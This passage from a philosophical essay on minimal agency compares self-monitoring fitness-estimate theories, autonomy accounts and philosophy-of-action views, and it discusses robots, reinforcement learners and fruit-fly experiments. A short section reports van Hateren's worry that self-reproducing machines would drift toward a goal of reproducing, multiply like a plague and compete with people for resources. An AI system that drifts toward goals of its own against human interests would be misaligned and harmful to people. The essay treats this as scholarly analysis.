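However, it leaves unclear what counts as an error, and the possibility of error was the most promising way to distinguish a fitness estimate from something that merely causes reduced change, such as large body size. Suppose a bacterium's estimate rises in the presence of a sweetener that it cannot digest. In an ordinary bacterium this is a mistake, because its ancestors had better prospects when they tasted real sugar. Now suppose that an exact copy forms by chance in a drop of the sweetener. Its internal quantity could be a bad estimate of its fitness or an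 excellent measure of sweetness, and it has no past to favour either description. Van Hateren could appeal to how well the quantity would track fitness under normal conditions, but a cell that has just formed has no history to determine which conditions are normal for it.

If past selection supplies the standard of error, the duplicate has no standard. So if the duplicate does have goals that it can fail to reach, the standard must come from something present in the organism now.

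### Goals from self-maintenance

Autonomy accounts base such a standard on how organisms keep themselves going. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio (2015) build their version on constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel channels blood. In a cell, the constraints produce one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane's materials. Matter and energy constantly flow through the cell, but each of these structures lasts only because the others are working. Moreno and Mossio call this closure of constraints.

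A thermostat also has constraints, such as its switch and metal strip, but a factory made them, and they would last just as long in a freezing room as in a warm one. Nothing in the device depends on its reaching 20 °C. The cell's activities maintain the organisation that makes them possible, so they can go well or badly by a standard that applies whether or not anyone is watching. A duplicate of the cell would meet the same standard from its first second, because its membrane would already depend on its enzymes. This is a version of the circular causation that Jonas thought could never explain need, and it is why Sachs thinks Jonas was wrong about science.

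Self-maintenance alone still gives a very crude standard, because a system either holds together or falls apart. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed this out in 2005 and proposed adding what he called adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before it reaches them. It can therefore do better or worse while still alive.

This comes close to self-monitoring. *E. coli* responds to whether its situation is improving or worsening, as Di Paolo requires, although it usually registers a chemical and not its own viability. Unlike van Hateren's view, Di Paolo's allows an adaptive response to follow a fixed rule. A cell that always pumped out salt when salt built up could count as adaptive without varying anything at random.

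In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use these ideas to define an agent as an autonomous organisation that helps to sustain itself by adaptively regulating its exchanges with its environment. They set three conditions for agency.

- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. An observer's decision to treat it as one thing is not enough, because one could then ask what makes the observer an individual.
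- **Asymmetry.** The system must be a source of its dealings with the environment and not just undergo them. A gull that tilts its wings to hold its course in a crosswind meets this condition, and a feather in the same wind does not.
- **Normativity.** The system must regulate those dealings by a norm that it generates itself, so that what it does can succeed or fail. A muscle twitch may start in the body and use the body's energy, but there is nothing it is failing to do.

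There is a good case that *E. coli* meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its motors with its own energy, and a run into poison is a failure by the standard of keeping the cell alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that protocells, chemical systems much simpler than a bacterium, can also be genuine agents. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) extends the account from protocells to human autonomy.

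The philosopher Fermín Fulda reaches a similar conclusion about bacteria through a different argument. He argued in 2017 that people who think agency requires cognition must treat bacteria as either automata or thinkers. In his view, bacteria adapt too flexibly to be automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinking creatures. He instead defines agency as a capacity to respond to opportunities for reaching one's goals and to obstacles in their way. By this definition, bacteria are agents even though they don't have minds.

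Fulda's proposal concerns what the whole organism can do, so it does not depend on finding a fitness estimate, which is an advantage as long as nobody has found one. But the definition assumes that the organism has goals, for which things can be opportunities or obstacles. If having goals required only flexible, persistent behaviour, the homeostat would have goals too, and a glass fibre between two of its magnets would be an obstacle. Excluding the homeostat requires something like the autonomy theorists' standard, which counts the cell but not the machine as having a stake in the result.

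### The charge of "as if" goals

Van Hateren denies that self-maintenance produces genuine goals. He first objects that it can be entirely deterministic, or involve random changes that no estimate controls, and that in either case it gives no agency in his sense. He also points out that self-sustaining processes are common outside biology. A tornado keeps itself going for a while, and a candle flame draws in its own fuel and oxygen. Finally, he argues that one could describe all of a cell's chemistry molecule by molecule, as one might in principle describe the weather, without mentioning the cell's organisation. Organisation would then be a useful idea for biologists but would not cause anything.

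Autonomy theorists have a good answer about the flame. It keeps itself hot, but it does not make its wick or wax, has no parts that build and repair one another, and does nothing different when it is about to go out. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, stress that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. They still find the existing accounts inadequate. They think Moreno and Mossio risk treating agency as a basic feature of life that needs no explanation, and that the approach of Barandiaran and colleagues is too permissive. The second complaint seems unfair if it means that any stable system would qualify as an agent, since the 2009 definition requires the system to generate its own norms.

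López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve agency for self-producing systems that adjust their interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. They agree with van Hateren's third premise, that looking ahead matters, but they ground the norms in self-production.

If a complete description of the molecules makes organisation redundant, it would seem to make van Hateren's fitness estimate redundant too, since the estimate is also a pattern in the cell's chemistry. Van Hateren replies that his theory also involves the approximate agreement between the estimate and fitness. This agreement affects how well organisms do, and he holds that no list of local interactions contains it.

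An estimate can fairly be compared to an accurate map. The map's agreement with the landscape explains why walkers who use it arrive, and why they would get lost if someone had moved the bridges. But each step of the walk has ordinary causes in paper, eyes, legs and ground. One can say that the agreement is an additional cause, or that it summarises how the ordinary causes fit together. A defender of autonomy can say the same two things about closure of constraints. Van Hateren needs a reason to call an estimate's agreement with the world an additional cause but closure of constraints a summary, and the control of randomness does not obviously provide one.

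Van Hateren's remaining objection is that self-maintenance matters to an organism only if existing is better than not existing. Autonomy theorists would probably answer that they need no such ranking, because their norm is conditional. If the cell is to go on existing, it has to take in sugar, and taking in sugar is part of what makes it the kind of thing that goes on. This gives no reason why the cell should care whether it goes on existing, but neither does van Hateren's appeal to a high estimate.

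Biologists have established that cells build and maintain themselves, as one view requires, but the overall fitness estimate that van Hateren's view requires is a conjecture. If biologists examined a bacterium thoroughly and found no such estimate, he would have to conclude that its goals were only apparent, even if it fed and repaired itself. He accepts that such organisms are possible, because evolution could in principle have worked without the loop, but he thinks it unlikely that it did so for long.

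His view accounts for reproduction better. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die within weeks. This behavior succeeds by the standard of fitness, but if an animal's only norm is to keep itself going, the fish causes its own failure. Autonomy theorists can reply that the system which maintains itself is the line of salmon across generations. But then the goal of spawning seems to belong to the line, although it is the individual fish that swims upriver to spawn.

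### Built machines

Neither side limits goals to living organisms. The 2009 definition is deliberately broad enough to include agents that are not alive, and van Hateren describes his loop without specifying a material. So one can ask what would happen if engineers built the loop into a robot.

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, considers robots that are supposed to move fast. In ordinary evolutionary robotics, the experimenter lets the fastest designs reproduce with small changes. The robots get faster, but their goals still depend on human ones. If each robot instead estimates its own speed and mutates more when the estimate is low, it has a feedback loop of the right form, with speed in place of fitness.

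Van Hateren doubts that this would be enough, for two main reasons. First, organisms multiply rapidly, which makes up for the many random changes that fail. Fast robots would need to multiply too, either because people copied them or because speed happened to help them reproduce. Second, the estimate is itself part of the robot. If the robots reproduced on their own, their estimates would change too, and the versions that served reproduction would spread. The goal of speed would slowly turn into the goal of reproducing. He expects this to happen faster in more intelligent machines, because intelligence involves constantly revising one's goals. Engineers might be able to shield the estimate from change, but he is not sure they could keep it shielded.

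The first reason is weaker than the second. Reproduction matters when the loop has to spread through a population, but the homeostat found stable settings without reproducing. A single robot could therefore use the same method to search for faster ways of moving.

Machines that copy themselves with variations could drift towards reproduction. But this concerns whether a machine's goal would last, and a goal can be its own without lasting for ever. Van Hateren's deeper worry is that a quantity with no counterpart in the robot's fitness would not refer to anything independent of human purposes. However, the robot's speed across a floor is as independent of its estimate as a bacterium's fitness is of the bacterium's estimate. The robot could overestimate its speed if its wheels slipped, but it has no stake in being fast.

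Reinforcement learning raises the same issue for existing systems. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that such systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Unlike a program that learns to label photographs, which only improves its answer to each photograph, they can exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs, as when a chess program gives up a piece to win ten moves later. If this ability is enough for agency, an agent needs neither controlled randomness nor self-reproduction.

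Butlin's case is good, but it concerns only whether these systems act towards goals, not whether the goals are their own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) divide this second question into two parts: whether the system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success come from the system or from outside. In their view, a program trained on labelled examples neither evaluates its own behaviour nor supplies its own criteria. A control system such as a thermostat does track how far it is from its target, and a reinforcement learner goes further because it can judge a whole course of action by its results. But people supply the criteria for both, through a set point or a reward function.

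Some programs generate their own rewards when they get better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others construct new goals from experience. Rafiee and Sutton regard these as steps towards evaluation centred on the agent, but they hold that no artificial system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation. Their view is notable because Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has no professional reason to understate the field's achievements.

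Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, who were themselves sceptical of this. Hardware or software separates a system from its environment, the system spends computing resources on interacting, and its programmers gave it a goal, such as maximising a reward, which Longin thinks trivially satisfies the last condition. Yet he also explains that the norms must come from the system itself, and a goal supplied by programmers does not obviously meet that requirement. Nor does a casing that someone else built show that the system separates itself from its environment, as individuality requires. His argument works only for a looser version of the conditions, and he concludes that such a broad notion of agency cannot be used to distinguish one AI system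 from another.

Still, if an external origin disqualified a reward function, it would disqualify most human and animal goals as well. Bears did not choose hunger, and the son in medical school did not invent his ambition. The autonomy accounts offer a better reason to doubt that a chess program has goals of its own. A bear that ignores its hunger starves, whereas a chess program that keeps losing runs as well as one that wins. Its programmers might delete it for losing, but then its survival depends on their wishes.

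A robot that has to find its own electricity slows down as its battery drains and stops if it finds none, which gives it something faintly like a need. But a flat battery does the robot no damage, and someone can recharge it a year later, whereas nobody can revive a bear that has starved to death. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent, and mention the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware and the skills it has learned. A machine would come close to closure of constraints only if it repaired its own hardware, including the parts that do the repairs.

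If it also reproduced and used an estimate of its own fitness to control its variability, it would meet van Hateren's criteria too. He thinks there are compelling reasons never to build such a machine. Machines of this kind would sometimes multiply like a plague and compete with people for materials and energy. Their overall goal would be to reproduce, and there would be no reason to expect that goal to agree with anyone else's.

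## Action and intention

An oak builds and repairs itself, so it may have goals by the standards of the autonomy accounts, but few people would say that it acts. Philosophers of action start from the contrast between, in Harry Frankfurt's words, quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". Suppose a woman raises her arm to stop a taxi, and later a doctor taps her knee and her leg kicks. Both movements come from her own nerves and muscles, but she does only the first. The random changes in a self-monitoring system also start inside it, and it is not obvious whether the system makes them or they merely happen to it.

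### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave the best-known answer, which ties action to intention. Suppose someone comes home and switches on the light, which warns a burglar that she is back. On their view, this is one event with two descriptions. She switched on the light intentionally and warned the burglar without meaning to. The event is an action because it is intentional under one description, so warning the burglar is also something she did. A knee-jerk reflex is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action.

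Speaks (2009) explains in *What is a theory of intentional action* that Anscombe was concerned with actions that the agent can know about without observing herself, and to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies. This "Why?" asks for a reason and not just a cause, and someone who honestly replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. Davidson added a causal account of reasons, which is the core of the standard theory. On this account, a desire and a belief together cause an action and make sense of it, as when a man opens the fridge because he wants milk and believes there is some inside.

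The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he has not performed an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Peacocke and Bishop think this is because the movement is not sensitive enough to what the climber intends. In an action, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber's panic would have opened his hands in much the same way even if he had meant to loosen only one finger.

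This creates a difficulty for self-monitoring systems, whether or not they have minds. A low performance estimate increases the spread of behaviour but does not select a movement. One of van Hateren's simulated organisms in bad conditions may shift three units up or three units down, and nothing in its estimate explains which. The estimate is more like the climber's nerves here than like an intention. Over many steps, behaviour does come to correspond to the estimate, because the organism tends to keep whatever raises it. If the estimate had responded to something else, the organism would have settled into different behaviour. So van Hateren could claim the required sensitivity for the behaviour an organism settles into, but not for its single movements, which are what Davidson's theory applies to.

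Davidson at first thought an intention was just a suitable desire and belief. Many philosophers now reject this, and Michael Bratman's work on planning is the main alternative. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train to Leeds on Friday, although driving would have been just as good. She stops comparing the two, buys a ticket, and turns down an invitation to lunch on Friday. Bratman thinks an intention is a commitment of this kind. Someone who has one tends not to reconsider it, has to work out how to carry it out, and rules out plans that conflict with it.

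The homeostat also leaves a good setting alone, but it has no future plans that could conflict with one another. A commitment is often most useful when things are going badly, as in the last miles of a marathon, but that is when a self-monitoring system becomes less settled. Even the simulated organisms that plan are not committed to their plans, which are more like the ideas a person has before deciding.

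In *Consciousness results when communication modifies the form of self-estimated fitness* (2014), van Hateren credits the basic loop with "an elementary form of agency", but he does not claim that simple organisms have intentions. In his account, purposes come only with planning. He wrote in 2013 that deliberate acts are possible for organisms with reasoning and consciousness.

In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) looks for conditions that a cat could meet but a bee could not. An intentional agent must have states that represent the world and guide its behaviour, including desires or something like them. It must also be able to get round obstacles, revise its information rationally, and act with some independence from the desires its biology or designer gave it. O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier. The homeostat is more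 flexible than this bee, since it abandons connections that do not work. But it has no stored information to revise, and it cannot ignore the limits Ashby set for it.

O'Brien also gives an example that bears directly on controlled randomness. When a computer receives a certain piece of information, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a built-in drive and a 20% chance of letting the drive lead to behaviour. Neither its designer nor its surroundings determine the result, yet O'Brien doubts that the computer itself is in control. Van Hateren could answer that these percentages are fixed, whereas an organism's would depend on how well it was doing. But the computer could also keep a running score and lower the 80% to 30% whenever the score was poor. Its behaviour might then suit its circumstances better, but one could still doubt that the computer as a whole, rather than just some part of it,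 was in control.

The standard theory faces a similar complaint, because it also explains action by events inside the agent. Its defenders reply that beliefs and desires are the agent's own thoughts, and that they guide a movement as it unfolds. That reply has much less support when a machine's only psychology is a running score.

### Is the estimate a belief or a desire?

The standard theory could still apply to a self-monitoring system if its performance estimate were a belief or a desire. Anscombe's example of a shopping list helps to distinguish the two. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "margarine" and the basket contains butter, the detective should correct his record. If the shopper's own list has "margarine" on it, he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the list would not fix the mistake. Beliefs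 should match the world, as the detective's record should, whereas people try to make the world match their desires, as the shopper does with his list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

In an ordinary thermostat, the sensor reading is a little like the detective's record and the set point a little like the shopper's list. In van Hateren's organisms, the fitness estimate is like the record, because it is wrong if it is 1.7 when the organism's fitness is 0.2. The organism has nothing that corresponds to a separate list, only a rule that makes it change more when the estimate is low. It is hard to see what this rule represents, though one could call it a standing desire for a high estimate.

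Beliefs also differ from the estimate in that their effect on behaviour depends on what the person wants. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, go out without one if she wants to cool down, and stay in if she wants to read. In the basic model, by contrast, a low estimate always increases variability. Planning makes the difference smaller, because an organism that estimates how well a plan would turn out has something like a belief about means, though in the model it still has only one desire.

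The estimate has more in common with discomfort. A man reading in a hard chair shifts every few minutes without any idea which position will help, and sits still for longer once he finds a good one. He is monitoring himself, and he doesn't need a belief about posture to do it. It is unclear whether his shifting counts as action, even though he is an adult human. O'Brien mentions people who whistle while they work, who seem to act purposefully without a purpose in mind. If such cases are actions, the standard theory is too narrow for people as well.

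### Van Hateren on what the estimate is about

Van Hateren's theory of intentionality concerns aboutness, the property that makes a thought a thought of something, not intentions in the everyday sense. He argues that an organism's estimate of its own fitness is about its true fitness. The estimate can promote later fitness only if it is similar to true fitness, whereas true fitness measures the organism's prospects whether or not anything estimates it. He concludes that the aboutness runs in one direction, from the estimate to fitness. He calls this minimal intentionality and accepts that it falls short of the kind that minds have.

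This one-way dependence is too common to explain aboutness. A moth's speckled wings protect it only if they resemble the bark it rests on, while the bark is the same whether or not any moth resembles it. By van Hateren's reasoning, the wings should be about the bark. Requiring an estimate to follow changing conditions would exclude the moth's fixed wings, but not the skin of a cuttlefish, which changes within seconds to match the sea floor. Van Hateren could also point to randomness, which on his theory loosens the connection between the estimate and the world. But random mutation shaped the moth's wings too, so a loose connection is not enough to make a useful match a representation.

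It is also unclear what numerical value the estimate should have. In the simulations, the spread of mutations is 3.6/(*f̂* + 0.1). Suppose another organism has an internal quantity *x* that is always twice its fitness, and that its spread is

$$\lambda = \frac{7.2}{x + 0.2}$$

At a fitness of 0.2, *x* is 0.4 and the spread is 12, as before. The two organisms would behave identically at every level of fitness. One could say the new organism overestimates its fitness by a factor of two, or that it estimates its fitness perfectly on a different scale. The organism has no marked scale to settle which description is right, just as a thermometer has none until someone marks it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But if *x* rises while the organism's prospects are falling, it is misleading on any scale where higher values are better.

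Errors about particular things require more structure. Van Hateren supposes that the estimator has components corresponding to parts of the process that determines fitness, such as food and predators. A bush could then activate the component for predators, or a hoverfly could activate a component for wasps. He thinks estimates can be strictly true or false only once a public language fixes what counts as a wasp. Before that, they are only more or less accurate.

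Van Hateren tests the idea on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On a dark night, a cow may look like a horse. If a thought is about whatever causes it, the thought "horse" would seem to mean "horse, or cow in the dark". Van Hateren answers that a mistake on one dark night is no reason to change the content of the horse component, since it distinguishes horses from cows in better light. This is a good answer for people, who see animals in many conditions, but it helps much less with *E. coli*, which has no better conditions in which it distinguishes food from the useless chemicals that attract it.

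The theory also ties intentionality to physical survival and reproduction. Van Hateren holds that organisms inside a computer simulation have no genuine fitness, and so no intentionality. The organisms in his model therefore do not estimate anything in his sense, and neither does the homeostat, which also has no fitness. He also predicts that a brain in a vat, connected to a simulated world, would become confused when it tried to talk to simulated people. But if their replies matched those of real people word for word, the brain would have no evidence that anything was wrong.

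Even if van Hateren's theory succeeded, it would not provide the states that the standard theory of action requires. Van Hateren attributes aboutness only to processes while they are running. A belief has it only while someone is actually believing it, and a memory trace merely helps to produce the belief later. The woman who plans to travel on Friday still has her plan while she is asleep on Wednesday, and that continuity is much of what makes the plan a commitment. On van Hateren's account, the sleeping woman has at most a physical trace from which she can form the thought again.

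### The spider and the pupil

Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the difference between action and mere movement lies in whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, not in what happened before it, where philosophers had looked. Guidance doesn't require constant interference. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and never touch the pedals, but he is still guiding it as long as he is ready to brake.

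A spider walking across the ground guides its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider is not guiding them. Frankfurt held that the same contrast holds between a person who raises her arm and one whose arm someone else lifts. So an account of action cannot rely on abilities that spiders lack. One reply is that some spiders may have intentions. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can take a long detour to reach prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. This weakens the example, but a simpler animal could replace the spider. Supporters of the standard theory have developed accounts of how intentions guide action. These may be adequate for people, but they do not cover animals without intentions.

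On Frankfurt's view, not all purposive movement is action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns, but a mechanism in her guides this movement, rather than the person herself. Frankfurt must therefore distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by a part of the agent, and he does not reduce that distinction to anything simpler.

A thermostat is only a mechanism, so what it does can't be distinguished from what happens inside it. *E. coli* can at least move itself, by swimming up a gradient, as well as be moved, by drifting in a current. A single tumble doesn't correct its course, but the cell compensates for wrong turns over many runs. One could still compare the pathway from its receptors to its motors to the pupil reflex. That comparison would be weaker if the cell's movement depended on an estimate of its overall fitness. Such an estimate combines many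 signals, so the cell's condition as a whole would influence how it moved, whether or not the response followed a fixed rule.

Each of the homeostat's four units changes its own connections when its magnet moves out of range, so the machine looks like four reflexes wired together. Whether the machine becomes stable depends on all four units, since one can make another unstable, but no part of it measures the stability of the whole.

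Tyler Burge defines primitive agency as coordinated, functional behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in coordination, and Burge counts this as action without supposing that the paramecium perceives or represents anything. Digestion is functional but is not action, because only part of the organism carries it out. According to the reading list for van Hateren's chapter in Ferrero's handbook, Burge derives natural functions and norms from the flourishing of living things.

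By this standard *E. coli* has a strong claim to agency and the two machines have none, since they neither flourish nor fail to flourish. But the standard depends heavily on what counts as "central". A shivering dog uses muscles all over its body to keep warm, yet it is natural to say that shivering happens to the dog. Burge can exclude shivering as peripheral to the dog's capacities for behaviour, but the central and the peripheral are much harder to separate in a single cell.

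### Machines, plants and animals

Fred Dretske gave learning the decisive role. He distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the trigger has that effect. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and triggers the boiler. The strip has that effect because an electrician connected it to the boiler. The electrician did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature, which is a reason for the electrician but not for the thermostat.

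In a 1999 paper comparing machines, plants and animals, Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change from red to white during the summer. The red flowers attract hummingbirds, and the white ones attract hawkmoths after the hummingbirds have left. Natural selection connected the season with the change of colour, so the explanation lies with the plant's ancestors. By contrast, a young bird that becomes sick after eating a monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs, and also viceroys, which look similar. Its internal state now produces avoidance because of what that state indicated when the bird itself fell ill. Dretske argued that the state's meaning therefore helps explain the bird's behaviour, and that the bird has a reason of its own.

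*E. coli* fails this test because natural selection connected its receptors to its motors, and nothing during the cell's life changes that connection. The homeostat does surprisingly well. Each of its currents indicates how far a magnet has strayed, and a setting lasts only if responding to that current in a particular way keeps the magnets near the centre. What the current indicates therefore helps explain why the present connection exists, and the explanation lies in the machine's own history. The homeostat learns poorly, because it keeps only its latest setting and cannot go back to an earlier one when old conditions return, but the test doesn't require a good memory.

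In a 1985 passage that Dennett quotes, Dretske writes that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents. His later test depends on how a connection came about, so it does not rule out machines simply for being machines. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin finds that even computer programs trained on labelled examples pass, so he needs a further condition to single out reinforcement learners as agents.

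Controlled variability alone does not meet Dretske's test either. A fox that is doing badly may change its habits at random and then keep the new ones because its estimate of how well it is doing has risen. It has not learned in Dretske's sense unless it has also come to respond to a particular sign. His test also has an awkward result for Frankfurt's example of the spider. An orb-weaving spider spins its first web without practice, so Dretske must explain the web as he explains the plant's change of colour. He could accept that the spider spins the web but deny that it does so for a reason.

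In *Making Sense of Animals*, Susan Hurley looks for a standard between a fixed response and human reasoning, and argues that an animal can have reasons of its own that it cannot think about. To have such reasons, it must not always respond in the same way to what it perceives, and it must be able to try another means to an end when one fails. The homeostat does try again after failing, but a magnet outside its limit always starts the switch, whereas a cat that sees a pigeon may stalk it when hungry and ignore it when full.

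### Treating a thermostat as a believer

Daniel Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for a special inner ingredient that makes something a believer. One takes the intentional stance towards a thing by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts is a believer in the only sense that matters. He accepts that a thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but adds that its beliefs are hardly about rooms at all, since the same switch could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to other equipment. If the thermostat had more sensors and more ways of heating the house, it would suit fewer other uses, and there would be more reason to say that its states are about the temperature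 of a room.

The obvious objection is that too many things then count as agents. One could say, for example, that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that describing a lectern this way doesn't help anyone predict anything about it that they couldn't already. This reply excludes lecterns, but it makes the case for thermostats look weak too, since anyone who knows that the switch closes at 19.5 °C can predict everything they could by attributing beliefs to the thermostat.

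The stance is more useful for the homeostat. Someone who treats it as wanting stability can predict that it will probably recover from a fault, without knowing which combination of settings will work, but not what it will do next. With *E. coli*, the stance predicts that the cell will move toward sugar, but not that it will move toward attractive chemicals it cannot use, unless one adds a desire for each of them.

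In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) also define agents liberally, as information-processing systems that model their environment in preparation for further interaction. They allow that a system of four electrons might qualify, and in principle even a single electron, if it could categorise its surroundings by its position and spin. Whether an atom qualifies depends on whether one regards it as a single thing or as made of parts. This definition may be useful in physics, but because it might include electrons, it cannot help much in deciding what the homeostat lacks.

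A deeper objection is that predicting a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs does not give it any. Most supporters of the standard theory hold that an agent needs internal states with the right content. Dennett denies that anything, including a person, has such content intrinsically, so in his view people have no intrinsic content that the thermostat lacks. Biologists face the same question when they explain the behaviour of bacteria and plants by their goals. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether such agency is real or just a useful fiction.

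Whatever beliefs are, the intentional stance cannot distinguish a spider that walks from one whose legs are moved in a sensible pattern by a hidden mechanism, because it can predict both equally well. Frankfurt's contrast between the two depends on what produces the movement, and an observer has to look inside to find out.

### People or insects as the model

Much of this disagreement comes from where philosophers begin. Davidson began with people who can give reasons, and he came to hold that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. On the standard theory, it would follow that a baby reaching for a toy does not act. This is hard to accept, and most philosophers who start from human action now avoid it by treating the standard theory as an account of one kind of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes this view, which allows for simpler kinds without mental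 representation. A bacterium that fails Davidson's conditions therefore does not act intentionally, but it may still have a simpler kind of agency.

Don Ross argues in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that starting from insects instead makes for a more consistent use of the concept of agency. The proposal has some appeal. An ant pursues much the same ends from one day to the next, whereas a smoker may buy cigarettes at noon and throw them away at night, and then looks more like a divided committee than a single agent. But if people are agents only by extension, the concept of agency does not require what seems most important about human action, such as knowing what one is doing and being able to justify it.

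O'Brien objects to very broad categories on practical grounds. Few interesting generalisations would hold for every member of a class that included both bees and adult humans. This is a good reason not to call bees intentional agents, but a weaker reason to deny that they are agents at all, since "animal" is a useful word even though it covers both sponges and people.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that some purposive actions occur without awareness of reasons, that others occur because the agent is aware of reasons, and that the two kinds need different explanations. Pacherie's 2026 book also allows for both kinds. It covers the classical account of intentional action and its limitations, then the minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency, and finally conscious and joint agency.

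An account that starts with insects still needs such conditions. Ross describes the prototypes as goal-directed and governed by feedback, and that description fits the homeostat about as well as it fits an ant. Burge would separate the two by asking whether a living whole is behaving, but by Dretske's test the homeostat is closer to being an agent than an ant that follows only its instincts.

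## Spontaneity

"Spontaneous" can mean at least four things, and behaviour can be spontaneous in one sense without being so in the others. The homeostat stays still until something disturbs one of its magnets, whereas an ant leaves its nest without any obvious prompting. This difference alone does not show that the ant is an agent and the homeostat is not.

In one sense, spontaneity means that a behaviour has no outside trigger. A frog's heart keeps beating for a while after a surgeon removes it, because some of its own cells set off each beat. The beats are also regular, so anyone who has timed a few can predict the next.

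Behaviour can be unpredictable without being random. Imagine a toy car with a chip that stores a number *x* between 0 and 1. Every second the chip replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the car turns left if the result is below 0.5 and right otherwise. If one car starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, then after 12 seconds the first has reached 0.55 and turns right, while the second has reached 0.15 and turns left. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic, because small differences at the start grow into large ones. The starting number determines every turn, but someone who measures it slightly wrong can't predict the turns for long.

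Triggered behaviour can also be unpredictable. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes experiments on isolated leech nervous systems in which the same electrical pulse sometimes produces the pattern of signals for swimming and sometimes that for crawling.

Radioactive decay is random in a stricter sense. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, nothing determines when a radium atom decays. An atom that has lasted 10,000 years is as likely to decay in the next hour as one that formed this morning.

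The sense of spontaneity that matters most for agency is that the system itself originates the behaviour. A hungry cat wakes up and goes out to hunt. Even if her owner can predict this to the minute, it is natural to say that the cat started the hunt. By contrast, an epileptic seizure can begin without an outside trigger, nobody can predict it, and random events in nerve cells may help to set it off, but it is not something the person does.

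### Flies in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tested whether fruit flies turn without a trigger. They glued each fly to a small hook attached to a meter that measured how hard the fly was trying to turn. One group flew in place at the centre of a plain white drum, 58 millimetres across, with nothing to see, and their efforts to turn had no effect on their view. Two other groups could steer, because a motor rotated the drum in response to their efforts. One of these saw a single black stripe and the other an even texture. Each group had 13 flies, and each fly flew for 30 minutes without a break.

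Even in the blank drum, the flies kept producing short bursts of turning force, which correspond to the sharp turns that flies make in free flight. The researchers examined the intervals between bursts to find out what kind of process could produce them.

The simplest candidate is random noise with a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. If a fly turned at random once a second on average, about 0.7% of the intervals between turns would be longer than 5 seconds, and about 1 in 22,000 would be longer than 10 seconds. The real flies had too many long intervals to fit this pattern.

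Noise whose average rate drifts at random can produce enough long intervals, but it does not explain the order of the flies' intervals. When the researchers shuffled a fly's intervals, the shuffled sequences rarely matched the original on a measure of overall pattern. Shuffling made no such difference to simulated noise with a drifting rate. A cascade of random processes, each driving the rate of the next, came closer, but its intervals were less strongly related over long stretches than the flies' were.

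Finally, the researchers used part of each recording to predict the rest. Their predictions improved when they allowed for nonlinear effects, in which the output does not change in proportion to the input. The toy car's formula is nonlinear. Maye and colleagues concluded that fly brains contain a mechanism that initiates behaviour, and that noise is not the main source of the variability. They also wrote that the results exclude all essentially random models, but the evidence does not support this, because they had rejected only a few such models and random processes can be combined in endless ways.

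The researchers point out that the experiment does not rule out determinism. The mechanism could follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable because it amplifies tiny differences. The experiment also does not rule out every outside influence. The researchers did not control sounds, and a fly on a hook may be trying to escape. However, the hook was there the whole time, so it can hardly explain why a fly turned at one moment and not another.

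These results are good evidence that flies turn without an outside trigger, and that the timing of their turns is more than simple noise. They provide little evidence about self-monitoring, because nothing the flies did in the blank drum made their situation better or worse.

*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses these experiments using measures of algorithmic complexity, which depend on the length of the shortest computer program that can generate a sequence. It also classes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness. This supports the original analysis but is not evidence from a new experiment.

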